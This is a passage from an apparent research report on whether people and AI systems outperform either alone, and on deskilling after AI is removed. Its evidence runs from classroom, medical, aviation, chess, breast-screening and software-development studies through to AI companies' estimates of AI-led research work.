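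One-way advice also works better when the AI's confidence is informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that each gave the right answer 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For each 0.1 increase in this separation, measured on the same scale as AUROC, the pair's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points relative to its better member.

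### Ordering stock and predicting fundraising

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a task where each decision affects later ones. In a classroom game, 69 participants ordered stock for three products to maximise profit. They had help from a standard formula and sometimes from a language model, which saw the formula's recommendation and gave its own with reasons.

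| Who placed the orders | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model, with a person's written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People advised by both the formula and the model did about 10% better than the best baseline. In the person-only baseline, people also saw the formula's recommendation, which probably made that baseline harder to beat. People helped partly by noticing that some orders had gone missing. The formula still counted these orders as on their way, and the model didn't always detect the error.

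An average like this can rise even if no pair outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. Suppose the AI scores 70, half of the people score 60 and half score 80. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the pairs average 75. That is higher than the average of 70 for both the AI and the people alone, but each pair has only matched the score of its better member.

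Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the pairs with a stricter baseline, which takes the better of the person alone and the AI alone, separately for each person. Ferrario's benchmark is stricter still because it takes the better answer for each case. Against the person-by-person baseline, the average gain was clear for one product and could have been due to chance for the other two. Even so, Baek and colleagues estimated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either would have done alone.

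Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no synergy between people and language models in predicting how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training made their forecasts over three days in autumn 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final order, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Merging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was lower than the model's score alone.

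The researchers merged rankings that the investor and the model had each already completed, so the investor could not question the model or decide when to overrule it. The baseline also benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which of about 20 models would come first, and their average score was 0.51. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models finished in only a moderately similar order.

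The choice of measure mattered as well. The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five.

### What could reconcile the results

Conversation alone isn't enough to produce synergy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians worked through written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, those who couldn't had 74%, and GPT-4 alone had 92%. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That left them little time to learn how to use GPT-4. In Amin and colleagues' model of AI advice, someone who weighed the advice perfectly could never do worse for having it, so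 a pair that falls short must be using its information badly.

Relative ability fits the results better. The table lists the comparisons above that used percentage scores, ordered by the machine's lead over the person.

| Task | Kind of help | Machine's lead over the person | Pair's lead over the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama | Conversation | −16.5 points | +16 points |
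| Birds | Advice | −8 | +9 |
| Book reviews | Advice | −3.7 | +3.5 |
| Beer reviews | Advice | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| LSAT questions | Advice | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Multiple choice, GPT-4o | Conversation | +15.5 | about +8.5 |
| Hotel reviews | Advice | +18 | −4 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | Conversation | +18 | −16 |

The pair fell short only where the machine was 18 points ahead. Eight results from different tasks and different people can't establish a threshold, but they fit the pattern in the 2024 collection. The other two tasks also fit it. The pair gained at ordering stock, where the person and the model were nearly level, and the combination lost at predicting fundraising, where the best model was far ahead of the best investor. Conversation may still help, since people talking to GPT-4o gained even though its lead on the multiple-choice questions was almost as large as the AI's lead on hotel reviews.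 But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that conversation was the reason.

Dividing the work could change this pattern, because a machine that is better overall may still be worse at some part of the task. That would help to explain why people improved on the model's stock orders. They could do so just by spotting the missing deliveries, without calculating better than the formula or knowing more than the model.

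If relative ability matters most, stronger models should make synergy rarer on tasks like these, even as they help people more. The experiments used models too old to test this well. The agents that compiled *AutoAnalysis* ran on GPT-6 Astra, while Riedl and Weidmann's participants used GPT-4o. Baek and colleagues used newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in the part of their study without people, but these were smaller models from late 2025.

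Repeating the old tests with current models wouldn't be enough. The ChatBench questions come from MMLU, a standard test on which leading models had passed 90% by 2025, as Margondai and colleagues note. If a model scores 95% alone, a pair can beat it by at most 5 points. A better experiment would use harder questions and randomly assign people to an old or a new model, and either to receive its advice or to converse with it. This would separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the machine's lead over the person.

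### What short tasks with answer keys leave out

Most of these experiments count every error equally. Suppose in 1,000 cases a machine makes 10 errors, one of which kills a patient, while a pair makes 14 harmless ones. The machine is more accurate, but a hospital could reasonably prefer the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth keeping in the system for this reason, and recommend measures that account for how serious each error is.

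The experiments also tend to be short. A person who has answered nine questions with an AI may later work with it much better or check it much less, and a single session can't show what happens to the person's own skills.

The 2024 analysis left out tasks that either the person or the machine can't attempt alone, because there would be no solo score to compare with the pair's. Yet combining people and machines may be most necessary for these tasks.

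A machine can be scored on its own only after someone has turned a problem into a question it can attempt and decided what counts as a right answer. In these experiments, the researchers did both before the participants arrived. The experiments therefore can't measure what people contribute by choosing the question, or how well a machine helps them form it, as Licklider hoped it would.

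## What people can do after the machine is taken away

Most experiments that compare people with machines end without testing the people again after the machine is taken away. Such a test gives some evidence of where any gain came from. Suppose someone scores 60 alone and 80 with a machine. If they return to 60 without it, the extra 20 points came from the machine or from the way the two worked together. If they score 70 instead, they have learned something, while a score of 50 means they have lost some ability.

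People also improve with ordinary practice, so it is useful to compare them with similar people who worked without the machine, as well as with their own starting point. A student might score 40 before a lesson and 45 after doing it with a chatbot, while similar classmates without one reach 50. The student has learned, but less than they would have without the machine. Medical writers have separate words for these effects. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing *deskilling* (losing a skill), *never-skilling* (failing to develop one) and *mis-skilling* (learning the machine's mistakes).

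### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

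One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to help the student solve the problem. The third had a tutoring version, which used the same model but was given the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer. The table gives scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

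| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The estimated exam loss was 5.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practiced with textbooks.

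The researchers also asked the plain chatbot to answer each practice problem ten times, and it was right 51% of the time. Students who used it scored 42, so they may have done worse than if they had copied every answer. The two figures are only roughly comparable, though, because of the exam graders' marking scheme.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether the chatbot's mistakes had misled students. If so, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors were easier for students to catch, but they lowered practice scores about as much. Most students had asked for the answer, so the most likely explanation is that they copied it and missed the practice. Withholding answers therefore probably protected the tutoring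 group, but its chatbot also had the correct solutions, and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately.

The students didn't notice the effect. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

The 17% figure compares these students with other students rather than with their own earlier performance, so it measures weaker learning, not lost ability. The students also took the exam within the same session. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, adds that the experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty.

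### Doctors with and without a polyp detector

Experienced doctors, unlike students who are still learning, already have a skill they could lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The study covers 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them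 in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, published in *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

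The detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the AI arrived. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. Tracking similar centres that didn't use AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

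Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who looks less carefully without AI could find fewer adenomas while still being able to recognise every one, and a reminder might be enough to correct that.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

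| Doctors | Unaided, before | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. That counts against a loss as large as the Polish one but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

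The less experienced doctors appeared to keep some of their gain, but mainly because the work was shared out differently. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before the AI arrived, but only 56 of 476 after it was removed. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the improvement almost disappeared. That adjustment doesn't account for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make finding a polyp more likely. Doctors at this stage should also improve with practice anyway, so a lack of improvement could be a sign of slower learning. The trial can't settle this because it had no group that trained without AI.

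The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so this study wasn't randomised either. It is reasonable to worry that experienced doctors lose skill, but the present evidence has not established that they do. The effect on patients is also uncertain. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small.

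### When the gain lasts

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had been allowed to use AI while learning still did better after it was taken away. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

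The gain of 6.7 points is modest, equal to a third of a question on that five-question test. It may understate how much AI helped the students who used it, because about a third of those allowed to use it didn't. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept their test gains, while students who had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones that day but not a week later. But the students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

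In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for those who worked without it. But on a quiz about the work they had just handed in, the AI group scored 41% against 53%, and only 48% could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. The gap was about the same two days later, so the AI group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Remembering code isn't the same as being able to write it, and an experiment by Shen and Tamkin comes closer to measuring skill. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers randomly given AI while learning an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) ended up with a weaker grasp of it.

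Other randomised experiments also disagree. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practised fractions with AI solved fewer problems once it was removed than people who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gain from using AI carried over to questions people answered without it, and found no sign of harm.

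These results may depend on which part of the work the machine replaced. Students learn to solve problems by solving them, so a chatbot that gives them solutions removes the practice. Someone learning about gene editing mainly needs to understand explanations, which a chatbot can supply. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching.

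A course can also use AI in a way that makes copying less useful. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who used the same mathematics software with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Some students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so one copied answer wasn't enough. Among these students, those with the tutor scored about 3 points higher a week later on the type of question they had practised first, though the evidence for this gain is weak. They did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't practised.

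Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The researchers compared students who started using AI at different times but did not assign anyone to start, so some may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

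### What dependence on a tool can show

If someone performs worse without a tool, that shows they depend on it, but not that the capability was never theirs. A short-sighted driver who can't read road signs without spectacles still knows what the signs mean. A lecturer who loses her notes may have to stop, although she wrote them and can answer questions about them. Similarly, Otto's need for his notebook doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of his mind.

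Keeping the tool and changing the person is often more informative than removing the tool. Someone who can't read will get nothing from the driver's spectacles, and a stranger with the lecturer's notes will struggle with the first question from the audience. The user's identity matters much less with a chatbot that gives out answers. Both chatbots in the Turkish school narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

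When a gain does last, the person has the capability, though it may be partly due to the machine. Contractor and Reyes's students took the second test by themselves, using knowledge that a chatbot had helped them acquire.

The timing of the test also matters. People who have arranged their work around a tool will perform worse when it first disappears, even if they could manage without it after a few days. A doctor who recovers in a week has lost much less skill than one who needs a year of retraining, yet both might get the same score on the first morning. Researchers could measure the difference by testing people repeatedly until they regain their old level.

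### When it matters to manage alone

Skill without the machine obviously matters when the machine can fail or be unavailable. How much it matters depends on how often that happens. Suppose AI adds *g* points to a doctor's old detection rate when it is on, and dependence on it costs *l* points when it is off. Then the AI improves detection overall only if

share of examinations with AI > l / (g + l)

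Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI also lowers doctors' unaided detection rate by the 6 points seen in Poland, AI has to be on in more than 43% of examinations for overall detection to rise. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the unaided doctors in such trials may already have become worse through using AI. If their detection rate had fallen by 6 points, AI would have added only 2.1 points to their original rate, and it would have to be on in more than 74% of examinations.

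People may also need the skill to check the machine's work, though checking can be easier than doing. One practice problem in the Turkish school asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, which is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student who couldn't have found that answer can still check it by putting in x = −2 and y = 3, seeing that the left side equals zero, and noticing that the x and y terms match those of the original line. But a doctor needs much the same skill to check whether a shadow on the screen is an adenoma as to find one.

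Today's experienced doctors may lose some skill, but they learned before the software arrived. *Ontological deskilling* describes the concern that trainees will miss the repetition and correction through which people build such skills, much as Bainbridge feared for operators of automated plants. A hospital could have trainees do some examinations without AI, even when its experienced staff always use it.

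Losing a skill may do little harm where none of these needs arises. Few people are worse off because calculators have weakened their long division. Bastani and colleagues accept the comparison with calculators but argue that chatbots are different, because they cover far more of what people need to know and often make mistakes. Since 2023, chatbots have become more accurate, at least in school mathematics, where current models are rarely wrong, but they also cover even more of what people need to know. A programmer who can't recall a line of code can open the file, but one who never learned how the library works will have trouble telling whether that line is causing the fault.

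## Working systems in cockpits, chess, breast screening and software

Experiments usually give one person one machine and a short task. At work, people also have colleagues, checklists and years of practice, and they may reorganise the job around a new tool. Researchers who observe a working system can see these arrangements and how they change, but they can rarely remove one part to find out what it contributed.

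### Remembering speeds in a cockpit

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which change the wing's shape and give it more lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft gets too close to a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. Extending the panels while the aircraft is still flying much too fast puts a heavy load on them, so the crew must make each change at close to the right speed.

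Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), explained how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, keeps track of these speeds. He is a qualified pilot and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. The work has four stages:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, that pilot turns a booklet of cards to the page for 122,000. The card lists eight speeds, from 227 knots with the panels fully retracted to 128 for landing with full flaps.
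2. The same pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places around the edge of their own airspeed dial.
3. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
4. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out something like "plus four, seven down", meaning 4 knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute.

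With the bugs in place, a pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a marker, rather than recall that the next speed is 177 knots and compare it with the dial. Hutchins objected to calling the bugs a memory aid because they don't improve the pilot's own memory. He concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, using the card, the bugs, the spoken calls and the pilots' training.

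This claim is about how the job gets done and doesn't depend on whether the dial is part of anyone's mind. A psychologist who tested pilots' recall of the speeds would learn little about why the aircraft lands safely. Much of the selection also took place long before the flight. The pilot picks one card, but whoever calculated the table had already set the eight speeds on it.

Hutchins also found a use for the orange bug that its designers hadn't planned. Its base covers about 10 knots on the dial, so if the needle points to any part of it, the speed is within 5 knots of the target. The pilot who isn't flying has to speak up only about larger deviations, and can spot them without subtracting. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar pointer on the Boeing 757 and 767 don't give the width of the base. A laboratory test of the bug's intended purpose would probably have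 missed this use.

The same speeds appear on the card, on two dials and in what the pilots say, which gives the crew several chances to notice a slip. But they all come from one choice of card, so if the pilot turns to the wrong one, they will all match and all be wrong. The card also shows the weight it applies to and usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can catch that mistake by comparing the two, unless the display itself is wrong.

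Hutchins called his description "somewhat stylized". He took the procedures from an airline's manual and didn't report how often crews set the bugs wrongly or how well they would manage without them. His study shows how a cockpit can remember its speeds, but not how reliably. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later critique, accepts that studying the crew and equipment together was an advance on studying individual pilots, but argues that Hutchins's paper and a 2011 study of the same task both fall short of describing the whole system.

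### Chess with a computer at the table

In chess, unlike in aviation, a machine can easily compete alone. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beat them all. Twelve years later he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls asking what would happen if people and computers played as partners instead.

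Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in 1998 with a computer beside each player. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers may have cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation, but a few games between two people are weak evidence.

*The Rise and Fall*, an online history of this kind of chess, says the format proved that people and computers together could reach a level neither could reach alone. Matches like Kasparov's couldn't have proved that, because both players had a computer and there was no machine-alone score to compare with theirs.

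A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 came closer, because people and computers could enter in any combination. Kasparov reported that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. According to Collins in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine can beat strong players with a machine if their process is better. He used "process" to mean how the amateurs directed their computers, including which positions they made the computers examine deeply.

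If Kasparov is right, much of the winning team's capability lay in how its members divided the work. This is plausible, since the amateurs understood chess less well than the grandmasters they beat. But they also had three computers, and the tournament didn't test their method with one computer or in a grandmaster's hands. Nor does winning one tournament show that a team is the best. In the standard rating system for chess players, a side's expected score per game is

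E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is its rating advantage. A team that is 50 points stronger should score about 57%. If no games are drawn, it will win an eight-game match outright only about 53% of the time.

Chess engines are much stronger now than in 2005, so the result is weak evidence of whether a person can still add anything to one. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that human–computer teams won 53 games in that year's main freestyle event and computers alone won 42. We can't tell from those totals whether the teams were better without knowing how many games each kind of entrant played.

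More recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, whose international federation lets players use engines and gives them days to think about a move. Nearly every game in its strongest tournaments is now a draw. If skilled people could often improve on an engine's choices, the best players should win more often.

However, draws don't prove that people add nothing. A perfectly played game may well be a draw, and a person might occasionally save a game that the engine would have lost by itself. A better test would be a match of several hundred games between an engine and the same engine with a human partner, on equal hardware and with equal time. The games should start from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws. Until someone runs such a match, the best guess is that a person adds very little to a current engine's play. The person still decides which openings to study and what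 to learn from the game, which the score doesn't measure.

### Giving a second reader to the scans that need one

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI system sorted the mammograms first. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and the suspicious areas the system had marked.

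Hernström and colleagues published the main detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the *interval cancers* in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, in this case within two years.

| Result | AI sorting | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
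| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI sorting, the Swedish radiologists did 44% fewer readings, or about 920 fewer for every 1,000 women, and found 29% more cancers. The Korean specialists described earlier also found more cancers with AI, but they still read every mammogram. Advice alone can save work only if it makes each reading faster, while sorting saved work by changing who had to read each mammogram.

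Taking a second reader away from most mammograms can't by itself explain the extra cancers found. The risk scores and the marks on the images probably helped. Sorting may also have helped radiologists concentrate. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and 5 of them are among the 100 with the highest scores, that group has one cancer for every 20 mammograms, while the other 900 mammograms include only one. People are better at spotting events that are less rare. But the trial introduced the sorting together with the scores and marks, so it can't show how much each contributed.

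The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone and none in which a single radiologist read without AI. We therefore can't use it to measure synergy, or how much either the AI or the radiologists added to the result. It compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, which is the choice a health service faces. Because the women were assigned at random, the trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the observations of cockpits and chess tournaments.

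The interval-cancer result is less impressive than the detection result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI sorting was not more than 20% worse. AI sorting may also be better, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, which is encouraging but uncertain for the same reason.

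If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, for example at the next screening, or would never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show which, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have made the woman ill. The number of cancers found at the next round should help to separate early detection from needless detection.

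### Writing code faster than people can check it

The organisers of the MASAI breast-screening trial redesigned the radiologists' work when they introduced the AI, so the radiologists had less to read. At one software company, AI gave reviewers more to read, and the company changed its review process over time.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of each engineer's accepted *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes submitted for checking before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

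The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for changes in their colleagues' output over the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, which is all an afternoon-long experiment could have captured, and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used AI more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so it might have come from AI or from something else.

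The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may simply use it more. But they don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance.

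Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company increasingly used software to review the code.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

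Throughout, a person silently approved about half of pull requests. Even so, human review slowed things down. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month. The company still doubled its output, partly because it stopped requiring a person to review everything.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality when developers took up AI. These developers didn't have a larger share of their pull requests undone afterwards. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but a security hole or a badly organised program can go unnoticed for years.

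*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same change in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. Rates were lowest, below 30%, among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". People had reviewed only about half of this group's work even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of the lack of review reflects who these contributors are and not an effect of AI.

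### From more code to more software

Extra pull requests are useful only if they lead to software that somebody wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much the gains in writing code led to more shipped software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

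The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of coding tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task by themselves. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version of a program.

| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
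| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by *weak links*. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to release. If the two are poor substitutes, extra code soon stops helping. With equal weight on both, a simplified version of one stage is

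output = [½A^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, tripling it by 24%, and an unlimited supply by only 26%. Getting much more out of this stage requires raising H or needing less of it.

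Other explanations also fit the figures. A release counts once whether it contains two new features or ten, so developers may have been putting more into each one. AI may also write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the line count. Or people may have run out of ideas for software worth releasing, which would be a different human limit from slow review.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't. So bigger releases probably haven't brought users a large gain, at least in consumer software. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether users hadn't found them yet, and their data leave out most software companies write for themselves.

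We can't infer from this evidence how intelligent the developer and the AI are together, because the same pair looks 17 times as productive if we count lines of code and 1.3 times as productive if we count releases. Laboratory tasks usually end when the code works, so they don't show this difference.

### Who leads the work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that such companies report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the best-known result. This estimate is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models, and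 people supervised the work Claude led.

A month later, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It is tempting to subtract this from 100 and conclude that AI handles 12% of the work at Google and 26% at Anthropic. But the two figures could both be true of the same company. Suppose that a laboratory makes 100 code changes:

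| Who did what | Changes |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 12 |
| AI led, with a person steering or contributing | 14 |
| A person led | 74 |

AI led 26 of these changes, and a person steered or contributed to 88. The 14 changes in the middle row count towards both figures because AI led them with help from a person.

The companies also counted different things. Research and development includes choosing questions and interpreting experiments, which may never produce a code change, while one large project can produce hundreds. A model that rates another version of itself may overstate or understate how much that version contributed. Having independent people rate a sample of the same work would show which.

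Neither figure measures how much slower Anthropic's progress would be without Claude. If Claude led work that the staff could have done almost as quickly, the company would lose little progress without it. If other projects were waiting for that work, the company could lose far more than 26% of its progress. Measuring the difference would require a similar laboratory that didn't use AI, and none of the leading companies is likely to provide one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor guide to how much faster the company works.

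Google DeepMind's statements show how much AI's apparent contribution to AI development depends on the measure. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could do a lot of useful work without speeding up overall progress, for example if progress would otherwise have slowed.

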